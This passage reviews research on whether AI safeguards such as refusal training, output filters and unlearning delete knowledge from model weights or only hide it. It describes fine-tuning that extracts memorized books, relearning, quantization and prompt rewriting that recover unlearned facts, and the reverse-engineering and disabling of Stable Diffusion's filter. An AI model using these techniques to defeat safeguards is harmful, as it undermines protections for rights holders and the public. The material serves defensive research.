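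They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. For 15 of the authors, they fine-tuned each model on the same writer's other books. For the remaining 32, they used only novels by Haruki Murakami. Their measure was the share of a book that the answers, taken together, had copied:

**coverage = words inside at least one copied run of five or more words ÷ words in the book**

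They did not count runs that merely repeated the wording of the summary.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o followed the plots in its own words. Its average coverage was 7.4 percent, and it copied no more than 26 consecutive words at a time. Liu and colleagues ran this baseline on all the books only for GPT-4o because it was expensive, but the other two models behaved similarly in preliminary tests. Across the three fine-tuned models, average coverage was 35 percent for books by authors in the fine-tuning data and 49 percent for books by the other 32 authors. The highest figures were 92 percent of *Coraline* and 86 percent of *Twilight*, both from GPT-4o, and 85 percent of *Sapiens*, from Gemini. Some answers contained more than 460 consecutive words from a book.

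These percentages are much easier to reach than those of Ahmed and colleagues, who counted only passages of at least 100 words. Writers often use the same five words in a row by chance. To measure this, Liu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models' answers about one book with the text of an unrelated book, and found an average coverage of 11 percent. GPT-4o's original 7.4 percent is therefore no sign of memorization. In the Murakami experiments, 77 percent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6 percent were in runs of 50 or more. On average, the models reproduced roughly 3 percent of a book in runs of at least 50 words. For *Coraline*, the figure was 69 percent.

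An attacker without the books would also have trouble assembling a readable copy, because Liu and colleagues used the books themselves both to make the summaries and to find the correct parts of the 100 answers. Their experiment is better evidence of what the weights contain than of a practical way to pirate novels.

### Separating recall from new learning

The thousands of passages of fiction used for fine-tuning don't explain the results. The models can't have learned the sentences of *The Handmaid's Tale* from Murakami, and a run of several hundred matching words can't be a coincidence. Liu and colleagues also checked whether the summaries had given away too much, and found that summaries sharing more words or names with the original passage did not lead to noticeably longer copying.

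Liu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with two other sets of texts to find out which part of it mattered, then tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels had yielded between 51 and 72 percent of the book, depending on the model. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well. Using as many machine-written stories as Murakami passages, in the same format, raised coverage only slightly, and the models almost never produced long copied runs.

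Training a model to expand summaries is therefore not enough to make it reproduce the books. Liu and colleagues think fine-tuning on Woolf's novels works because the models had almost certainly seen them in their original training, and training on familiar text again makes other memorized text easier to recall. That is plausible, but machine-written stories also differ in style from published novels, so a model fine-tuned on such stories may be less likely to write like Margaret Atwood. The comparison used only one test book, and it is stronger evidence that the text was already in the weights than it is for this explanation of how fine-tuning released it.

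A comparison within one family of models shows at which stage the text became hidden. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B both as a base model, which only continues text, and as an instruction-tuned version, which it had trained further to follow requests and behave as an assistant. Liu and colleagues measured the same books at each stage:

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92% |
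| Instruction-tuned | 10.5 to 24.5% |
| Instruction-tuned, then fine-tuned on Murakami | 49.7 to 80.3% |

Meta's instruction tuning reduced coverage to between roughly one and two times the chance level. Fine-tuning on a different author could not have restored the books if instruction tuning had erased them. Two French novels also reappeared, although all the fine-tuning was in English. The scores remained below the base model's, which could mean that instruction tuning destroyed some of the memorized text or only that the fine-tuning failed to recover it.

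OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn from". The weights contain no file with the text of *Twilight*, and courts have begun to decide whether what they do contain counts as a copy. The distinction hardly matters to anyone relying on masking if a few thousand training examples are enough to recover long passages.

### Fine-tuning services and the filters around them

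Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini through the providers' own services, with default settings and without access to either model's weights. A provider could inspect the examples that customers upload, but it would find nothing suspicious in summaries and passages of Virginia Woolf. Blocking copyrighted uploads would not help either, because the fine-tuned models reproduce books other than the ones uploaded.

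A customer could also recover memorized text by accident. In the fine-tuned GPT-4o's output, 40 percent of the copied runs longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the summary described. Someone who had fine-tuned a model to imitate a novelist could ask for a new scene and publish several of the novelist's own sentences without knowing it.

Fine-tuning does not touch a separate output filter, and Google's continued to work around the fine-tuned Gemini. It blocked some answers and returned the title of the book they matched, which lowered several of Gemini's scores. On three of the books for which Liu and colleagues report such blocks, Gemini's longest copied runs were much shorter than those of the other two models:

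| Book | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hunger Games* | 467 words | 305 words | 76 words |
| *The Kite Runner* | 165 words | 194 words | 51 words |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 201 words | 268 words | 59 words |

The filter is the most likely reason for the difference, since the three models otherwise memorized very similar parts of the same books. But it was much less effective against short runs of text. Gemini's total coverage of *The Hunger Games* was still 67 percent, higher than DeepSeek's. The filter was also unreliable, since Gemini produced 445 consecutive words of *Sapiens* even though that is one of the books the filter blocked.

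A provider that offers fine-tuning can keep some protection by filtering the outputs of every customer's copy. DeepSeek's weights are public, so its users can do the same fine-tuning without a filter.

### From famous books to private facts and dangerous skills

Famous books are the easiest material to extract. Web pages quote them, fans copy out whole chapters, and pirate libraries hold complete copies, so a model may see the same sentence many times during training, whereas a private phone number may occur on a single page. Liu and colleagues found that books with more ratings on Goodreads tended to have higher coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.70.

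Carlini and colleagues tested how much repetition GPT-2 needed, using web addresses that all came from one document. The model produced every address that occurred at least 33 times in the document, but none of the three examples that occurred 17 times or fewer. This is not a firm threshold, because GPT-2 memorized the 87-character string from ten occurrences, and larger models memorize more. Still, a number that Susan once posted on a forum is much less likely to be in the weights than the first page of *Harry Potter*. A number that a website repeats at the bottom of every page is more likely to be there than Susan's.

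A particular fact is also harder to extract than a particular book, because an outsider rarely knows which words came before it in the training data. The attacks on GPT-2 and ChatGPT didn't require that knowledge, but they returned whatever the models happened to produce, including the personal details of dozens of people nobody had asked about. That is bad for those people but of little use to someone seeking information about a specific person.

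Models can also combine memorized pieces into false statements, and such mistakes matter more with facts than with novels. GPT-2 wrote a news report about the real murder of a woman in 2013 and named a person who died in a 2016 nightclub shooting as the killer. ChatGPT was more accurate. Among its outputs that appeared to contain personal information, 86 percent had details that Nasr and colleagues found in their collection of web text.

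All this makes private facts harder to extract, but it doesn't make masking better at hiding those the weights contain. In experiments by Borkar and colleagues, fine-tuning on text that contained personal information brought back memorized e-mail addresses, much as fine-tuning on Murakami's writing brought back memorized passages from Atwood's.

The evidence about books applies less directly to dangerous skills. A novel is a fixed sequence of words, so a researcher can prove that a model has memorized it by comparing the model's output with the book. But a model that knows how to make a poison can explain it in words that appear in none of its sources. A test for copied passages would miss this knowledge, and so would a filter like Google's, which looks for matches with known texts.

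But refusal training hides both kinds of knowledge in a similar way, and fine-tuning can undo it for both. Liu and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples compromised a model's safety training, and even harmless examples could weaken it. It is less clear how useful the resulting answers would be to someone without training in chemistry. Liu and colleagues could check every sentence against a printed book, but a person who asks for a dangerous recipe usually has no correct version to compare it with and may not notice a wrong step.

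## Whether unlearning deletes knowledge or hides it

Retraining usually costs too much, so unlearning is often the practical alternative to a filter. If unlearning also leaves the knowledge in the weights, its advantage over filtering is much smaller than its name suggests.

### Three kinds of unlearning

Most methods use two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, such as papers on making viruses more dangerous, and the retain set contains ordinary material that the model should still handle well. Training then adjusts the weights to minimize

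**L_forget + α · L_retain**

where L_forget measures how much unwanted knowledge the model still shows, L_retain measures how badly it does on ordinary text, and α sets the balance. The methods differ mainly in L_forget.

Ordinary training minimizes −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the text. Gradient ascent reverses this by minimizing log p on the forget set. Because log p has no lowest value, the weights keep changing until the model loses unrelated abilities too. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a benchmark on which gradient ascent alone destroyed nearly all of a model's usefulness. Adding a term to preserve usefulness limited the loss to 18 percent. When that term is ordinary training on the retain set, researchers call the combination gradient difference.

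**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** adapts a method that trains chatbots on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It treats the forget set as rejected answers and leaves out the preferred ones:

**L_forget = (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)**

Here p₀ is the probability the original model gave to the text, and β is a setting. Once p is far below p₀, the loss is almost zero and hardly changes, so training stops lowering p. This makes NPO less destructive than gradient ascent.

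**RMU**, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on activations, the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. On forget text, it pushes the activations h at a chosen layer towards a fixed random direction u. On retain text, it keeps them close to their original values h₀:

**L_forget = ‖h − c·u‖² and L_retain = ‖h − h₀‖²**

where c sets how far to push. When a question concerns dangerous viruses, the later layers then receive something close to noise.

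None of these losses measures whether the weights still hold the knowledge. A small change that steers the model away from the right answer can lower the loss just as well as erasing the answer would.

### Relearning from unrelated facts

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the forgotten facts proves little, because the model may simply learn them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by using facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a whole set of facts, fine-tuned it on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. Learning when one event happened doesn't help a model work out when the World Health Organization was founded, so the right answer must already have been in the weights. They calculated

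**recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning**

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains on wrong answers. These figures are for unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5 percent. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25 percent, fine-tuning still recovered many of the historical dates.

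As a check, the researchers fine-tuned a model on invented people's birthdays that it had never seen. Its accuracy on other invented birthdays reached at most 31 percent, not far above guessing. But when they taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35 percent for two of the three methods. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, so unlearning can undo it more easily. If so, benchmarks that insert facts by fine-tuning make unlearning look more effective than it is.

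A high recovery rate is good evidence that an unlearning method only hid the facts, but a low rate doesn't prove the method removed them. It could have hidden each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest.

An attacker may not need any of the forgotten facts to recover them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten material restored more of it than harmless text on the same topic. In one test of gradient ascent, text on the same topic restored nothing, while text with the same structure brought back the forgotten keywords after a few updates. This may also partly explain why fine-tuning on one novelist's books released another's.

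Sometimes a better prompt is enough to recover knowledge after unlearning. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes rewriting questions, without changing the model's weights, to emphasize the key words that unlearning had trained it to neglect. This recovered about twice as much supposedly forgotten knowledge as randomly sampling answers to the original question.

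### Recovery by rounding the weights

A user can also undo unlearning by accident. People who run models on their own computers often quantize them, which means rounding the weights so that they take up less memory. With N bits per weight, a simple version replaces each weight w by

**Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = (largest weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)**

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and unlearning has changed another weight from 0.312 to 0.309. With four bits, the rounding step Δ is 0.1 and both values become 0.3, so rounding erases the change. With eight bits, Δ is 0.00625 and the two weights round to different values.

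Zhang and colleagues tested models whose unlearning objective included a term to preserve their usefulness. These models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83 percent after their weights were rounded to four bits. Rounding restores knowledge because developers deliberately keep the changes to the weights small to avoid damaging the model. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is typically 0.00001 or less in unlearning experiments, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of Llama 3 8B.

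Larger changes survive rounding better but do more damage. Zhang and colleagues tried confining large updates to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. This helped, but the results depended heavily on the settings. Pruning, which shrinks a model by setting its smallest weights to zero, could similarly undo unlearning if the changes are concentrated in those weights.

### What the hidden layers retain

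Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, proved that a model can keep a fact in its hidden layers while its outputs reveal almost nothing about it. In its last step, a language model turns the activations of its final hidden layer into a score for each possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If moving the activations in some direction raises all the scores by nearly the same amount, information stored along that direction has little effect on the output.

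Let S be the sensitive fact, R the activations, Z the next token, and C the prompt and the text so far. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Under the theorem's assumptions,

**I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S)**

**I(S; R) ≥ ½ · log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)**

Here μ_S is the average position along v for a given value of the fact. Var and N are two measures of how widely that position varies between facts, and τ² is the variance of the random noise along v. The upper bound on what the output reveals goes to zero with ε, which depends only on the model's last step. The lower bound on what the hidden layer retains doesn't contain ε. A developer can therefore stop the output from revealing anything about the fact by changing only the last step, which leaves the hidden layer unchanged.

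The theorem doesn't show that actual unlearning produces such a model. Its lower bound also requires a fact that varies continuously. For a fact with finitely many possible values, such as a phone number, N is zero and the bound is trivial, although the argument about the scores still applies.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer of several unlearned models to write answers from that layer's activations. When asked what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady had hosted Elton John's stag party, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder on one of its later layers produced the correct answer, 2005. On a set of invented biographies, decoders recovered more than the outputs revealed for nearly all the unlearning methods. They also recovered passages of news articles that the models no longer reproduced. RMU had done well in earlier tests in which simple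 probes chose among given answers, but it leaked more than other methods when a decoder could write freely.

The decoders were trained on 80 percent of the forgotten questions, and some of the remaining answers may have been guessable from those. Comparing the results with those from a retrained reference model would show how much of the leakage this explains.

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers trained to stop recognizing one class, such as birds. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features, to find the features that respond mainly to birds. They then moved these features in the unlearned model towards their values in the original model, overshooting tenfold, and checked whether the unlearned model classified the picture as a bird again.

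The ability to recognize the unlearned pictures usually recovered. On a standard set of small pictures, models treated with three of the methods went from recognizing at most 6 percent of birds to recognizing all of them. But a model retrained without the bird pictures also rose from 0 to between 96 and 100 percent. Jang and colleagues had started the retraining from a model already trained on a huge general image collection, and they concluded that the features came from there. The retrained model was therefore not a clean reference. Of the twelve methods, only one, which resets some layers to fresh values, showed no recovery on either set of pictures.

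This test is less convincing than relearning, because it copies information from the original model into the unlearned one. It shows that the later layers can still use the bird features, but not necessarily that the earlier layers still produce them. The model with reset layers may have failed to recover only because the new layers can't use the copied features. An attacker would also need the original model, and if he had it, he would have no reason to attack the unlearned one.

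### When a hidden feature cannot be recovered

In *Hidden, Not Deleted* (2026), Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri studied hiding in a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses sixteen input features into four numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Several features have to share space, and the researchers placed two of them, A and B, in opposite directions on one axis. Removing that axis removed both features and more than doubled the error on A.

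The output for B is a score plus a constant called the bias, with negative results set to zero. If the score is 0.5 when B is present and 0.1 when it is absent, a bias of −0.6 makes the output zero in both cases. Changing the bias to −0.2 gives 0.3 and 0, so the network detects B again.

Samanta and colleagues trained 100 such networks to stop reporting B while keeping fixed the first stage, which compresses the inputs. They measured how often a network gave a higher output to an input with B than to one without it, which guessing would do half the time. The suppressed networks did so 50.5 percent of the time. Restoring the old bias, a single number, raised this to 81.5 percent, close to the original 85 percent. Another repair, which removed the minus sign from negative scores, made the output larger, but mostly in response to A. A test of output strength alone would have counted this as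 recovery.

Recovery failed when the first stage could also change during suppression. B's contribution to the four numbers shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias left the score at chance. Training the other outputs was enough to cause most of this decline, even without the penalty for reporting B, because B was independent of the other features and its signal only disturbed their reconstruction. A more flexible detector reading the four numbers could still find B, scoring 72 percent, but adding a small amount of noise reduced that to chance.

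Some information about B was unrecoverable from the start because the shared axis records only the difference between A and B. An input with A at 0.3 and no B gives the same value on that axis as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no later stage can give the right value of B in both cases.

Samanta and colleagues' result suggests that ordinary training on the retain set might gradually remove unwanted knowledge that interferes with that training, though they don't claim that language models behave the same way. In a language model, knowledge of dangerous viruses helps predict ordinary biology texts, so training on those texts may preserve it.

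### Filters on unlearning benchmarks

These weaknesses make masking look better. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) tested simple prompts and filters on three unlearning benchmarks.

One benchmark tests models' knowledge of Harry Potter. Telling a small Llama model to answer as if it had never heard of the books halved its measured familiarity with them, but brief unlearning did better. The instruction also cut the model's accuracy on a common-sense test from 58 to 19 percent. GPT-4 with the same instruction did better on the benchmark than any of the unlearned models.

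On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, an output filter that searched for the authors' names blocked 92 to 100 percent of the answers it should have and never blocked an answer about anyone else.

WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Thaker and colleagues used a small model to judge whether each question would suit an ordinary college exam. If the small model judged that it would not, they told the main model to answer incorrectly. Lower scores are better in the first three columns of the table, and guessing scores about 25.

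| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 |
| Input filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 |

The results are better evidence that the benchmarks are weak than that the filters are strong. The name search did well on TOFU because nearly every question names its author, but it would fail if someone asked for the answer without the name. On WMDP, the filtered model still answered almost half the biology questions correctly. Thaker and colleagues also assumed that users would be curious but wouldn't try to get around the filter, and they presented their filters partly as a way to expose flaws in the benchmarks.

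The case for masking is still reasonable when people can reach a model only through a provider's service. These users see only the outputs, unlearning has not proved harder to defeat than filtering, and a filter doesn't require retraining the model. Filters also tend to produce clear refusals, while unlearned models were more likely to make up answers.

TOFU's stricter test compares the probabilities that an unlearned model and a retrained reference model assign to right and wrong answers. Masking can pass this test too. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the weights unchanged and checks whether each question resembles the material to be forgotten. If it does, the method turns the activations at one layer away from the direction associated with that material.

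When Turani and colleagues hid 1 percent of the fictional authors in TOFU, the benchmark's stricter test couldn't distinguish two of their models from retrained ones (p = 0.77 and 0.92, where anything above 0.05 passes). Using the same check to trigger refusals failed (p = 0.003), so the test can detect plain refusal. Their method also failed on the smallest model when they hid 5 percent of the authors. They state that the forgotten content stays in the weights, so passing the test is not evidence of removal.

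### Attempts at deeper removal

Even a model whose outputs exactly match those of a retrained one may behave differently after further training. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, proved this for models in which only the last step changes. After one training update on example i, the outputs for example j shift by

**−η · g · (φ_i · φ_j)**

where η is the learning rate, g depends on the error on example i, and φ_i and φ_j are the activations for the two examples. If two models start with identical outputs, g is the same for both. But if their activations differ, the product φ_i · φ_j may differ too, and a single update can make their outputs diverge.

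Dolgova and colleagues also constructed a case in which deleting a tiny share of the data makes a retrained model learn a feature that the original never had. To match the retrained model, an unlearning method would have to add that feature as well as remove the influence of the deleted data. In their experiments with image classifiers, methods that did well on standard measures often failed to reproduce features of the retrained model. The resulting models are poor copies of the retrained one, but a missing feature doesn't mean that they still contain the information they were supposed to lose.

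A language model's weights can retain an ability that its outputs no longer show. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted material. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the unwanted ability back, because the imitator had started from weights that contained it. The researchers then used distillation, training a new model with random starting weights on the outputs of an unlearned model. The new model learned the wanted behavior without picking up the unwanted ability.

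Distilling into an entirely new model takes a lot of computing power, so Lee and colleagues also developed a compromise called UNDO. They unlearn the material, add noise to a copy of the model's weights, and train the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model. More noise makes the removal more durable but requires more training to repair. At UNDO's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained without the material, and producing it took 60 to 80 percent as much computing power. Even 60 percent would be an enormous amount for a leading model. The main comparisons used synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, but UNDO also made unlearning more durable on WMDP.

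Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, looked for a less demanding solution by studying which directions in the activations unlearning changes. In dangerous biology texts, the directions with the most variation corresponded to words such as "virus" and "RNA", and even "the". Ordinary texts use these directions too, so changing them damages the model. An attacker's fine-tuning also has much of its effect in these directions. In one model, the top 50 received 34 percent of the attacker's changes and 33 to 41 percent of the changes made by existing unlearning methods, counting only changes within the directions the researchers analyzed. They received about 6 percent of RepSelect's changes.

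RepSelect weakens the part of each update that lies along these common directions. It multiplies the part along direction v_i by λ_min/λ_i, where λ_i is the strength of v_i and λ_min is the strength of the weakest of these directions. It therefore reduces changes along a direction ten times as strong as the weakest to a tenth of their size, and does not alter changes in more specific directions.

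Sondej and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on related dangerous material and measured the probability of the forgotten answers. Compared with the original model, RepSelect lowered this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods, across three models and five kinds of material. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probability on biology questions rose from 0.017 before the fine-tuning to 0.033 after. An attack designed against RepSelect recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

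RepSelect worked much less well on harmful tendencies. For answers encouraging animal abuse, only about a 13 percent reduction in the probability of each token survived fine-tuning. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds, leaving a particular 50-token answer with about a thousandth of its original probability. But many differently worded answers would serve an attacker equally well.

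The fine-tuning attacks used at most 447 examples and ten passes through them. Most unlearning methods fail against attacks this strong, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can use far more data and keep trying.

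## Keeping knowledge out during training

Filters offer little protection for open-weight models, because anyone can run the model without them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that research on safeguards designed for these models is still limited. The most direct safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the start.

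### The optional filter of Stable Diffusion

In August 2022 Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion and let anyone download its weights. The package included a safety classifier, switched on by default. The company told users in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that they could easily adjust the classifier's settings.

Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code what the classifier did. A program called CLIP turned each finished picture into a list of numbers representing its content. The filter then compared this list, x, with 17 stored lists, each representing an unwanted concept c:

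**similarity = (x · c) / (‖x‖ · ‖c‖)**

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. If the similarity to any concept exceeded a set threshold, the user got a black picture.

Stability AI had published the 17 lists of numbers but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues ran likely words through CLIP until the numbers matched, and recovered 15 of the 17 exactly. All of them concerned sex or nudity, so the filter let violent pictures through. It also raised odd false alarms, blocking 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit but none of Joe Biden doing the same.

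These flaws hardly mattered to people who wanted explicit pictures, because anyone who had downloaded the system could trivially disable the filter. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) recount in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that within months, online communities had formed to make sexual images of real people without their consent. OpenAI had released a comparable generator, DALL-E 2, four months before Stable Diffusion, but only as a service. OpenAI had filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, and it also filtered prompts and finished images. Users still got some explicit pictures, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make nonconsensual sexual images of real people on a large scale. Because OpenAI had both filtered its data and kept its weights private, we can't tell from this comparison how much each helped.

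Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data for version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, answered complaints by pointing out that users could fine-tune the model on such images themselves. He said that removing content from a trained model was difficult and that adding it was much easier. Users could therefore still make explicit pictures, but they now had to collect images and train the model on them, whereas before they only had to switch off a filter.

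Rando and colleagues advised developers that curating training data would probably prevent misuse much better than any output filter, but they had not tested this. Researchers tested it on language models three years later.

### Training without dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without potentially dangerous biology. Their filter worked in stages:

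1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. More than 90 percent of the documents passed this check and went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier assessed the rest and discarded those it rated as dangerous.

Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document that failed the word search, 8.4 percent of those in the main stage of training. All the models trained on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens.

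O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark on which earlier researchers had compared filters with unlearning. A model could get 46 percent right just by choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, where the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge and common sense.

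To measure resistance, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, checking along the way how many questions they could answer. For comparison, they used circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes dangerous text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing safeguards of this kind. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. That is what one would expect if circuit breaking had hidden knowledge that the filtered models never acquired.

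The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so an attacker could do more. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect the main constraint to be good training material, and point out that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. But that sum includes writing test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need.

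Anthropic ran a similar experiment at about the same time, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Filtering lowered their model's score on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing scores 25 percent, so the filter eliminated a third of what the model knew beyond guessing:

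**(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%**

Standard tests of other abilities showed no significant loss. But the model had little of the targeted knowledge to begin with, and two thirds of it remained. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the missing third.

Chen and colleagues also found it hard to choose which documents to remove. They built several classifiers and tested them on documents written by a language model. The most accurate one used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones on which the classifier had done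 well.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A data filter has to judge each document correctly before training. If it misses a paper on dangerous viruses, the model learns from that paper. A stricter filter catches more of these papers but also discards more harmless text. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used caught 98 percent of the dangerous documents at one setting, but only 44 percent of what it flagged was dangerous.

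That figure comes from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, who tried to make training more tolerant of such mistakes. They set aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and trained on all the text, but treated it differently depending on its label:

- **Text labeled as the unwanted subject** changes only the weights set aside for it.
- **Text labeled as harmless** passes through the network with those weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
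- **Text without a clear label** trains the whole network in the usual way.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method depends on the reserved weights absorbing unwanted text that the classifier has missed. Once these weights have specialized in a subject, they contribute most to predicting text about it, so training on more of that text mainly adjusts them, even without a label. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing its knowledge of Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabeled text. If a data filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

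In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They measured resistance to relearning by counting how many tokens of biology it took to bring the model's prediction error on biology articles down to that of an unfiltered model. It took 13 million tokens after unlearning with RMU and 92 million after removing the reserved weights, the same as for a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. The original training data contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so the attacker had to repeat much of the original biology training. The method made training on everything else about 5 or 6 percent less efficient.

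Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this approach to several subjects at once. They added a small module for each subject to every layer of the network, which then computes

**output = core(x) + m₁ · E₁(x) + m₂ · E₂(x) + …**

where x is the layer's input, each E is a module, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. In their main experiment the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. A virology paper always changed the virology module and changed the shared weights only about half the time. A single training run thus produced a model with sixteen possible combinations of subjects, whereas data filtering would need a separate run for each.

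Roland and colleagues scored each version by its compute ratio:

**compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to predict a subject as well as this version ÷ training the ordinary model received**

A ratio of 1 means that the version predicts the subject as well as the ordinary model does. Switching off a module lowered the ratio about as much as filtering did, in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. When half the training text had no label, the average ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. Much of any virology paper is ordinary English, which the model can predict without knowing about viruses, so even a ratio of 0.60 may not mean that the model knows much about the subject. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of whether the model could help someone do anything dangerous.

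To test resistance, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens of the removed subject. Models with modules switched off resisted about as well as filtered models and much better than an unlearned one. The attack was small, however, and they expect a larger one to partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

Neither experiment covered the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot, which might spread knowledge back into the shared weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses this for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. The developer trains the dangerous knowledge into certain experts and removes them before publishing the weights. The researchers report that the knowledge did not spread back during this training, because the model kept sending dangerous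 material to the same experts. *Pristine Models* (2026) describes a detachable branch for image generators.

Developers can keep the complete version of the model for users they trust, but anyone who stole its weights would get all of the knowledge. Anthropic, which collaborated with Roland and colleagues, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used their method in any production model and may never do so.

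### Filtering combined with active suppression

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether a developer could make a subject harder for a model to learn than if the model had never studied it. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They discarded the most medical fifth of their training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the discarded documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The model kept most of its other abilities.

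They measured resistance by the number of tokens from PubMed, a collection of medical papers, needed to bring the filtered model's prediction error on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model. The table gives this number, in millions, for the smallest and largest models.

| Method | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
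| Filtering documents, then unlearning with RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
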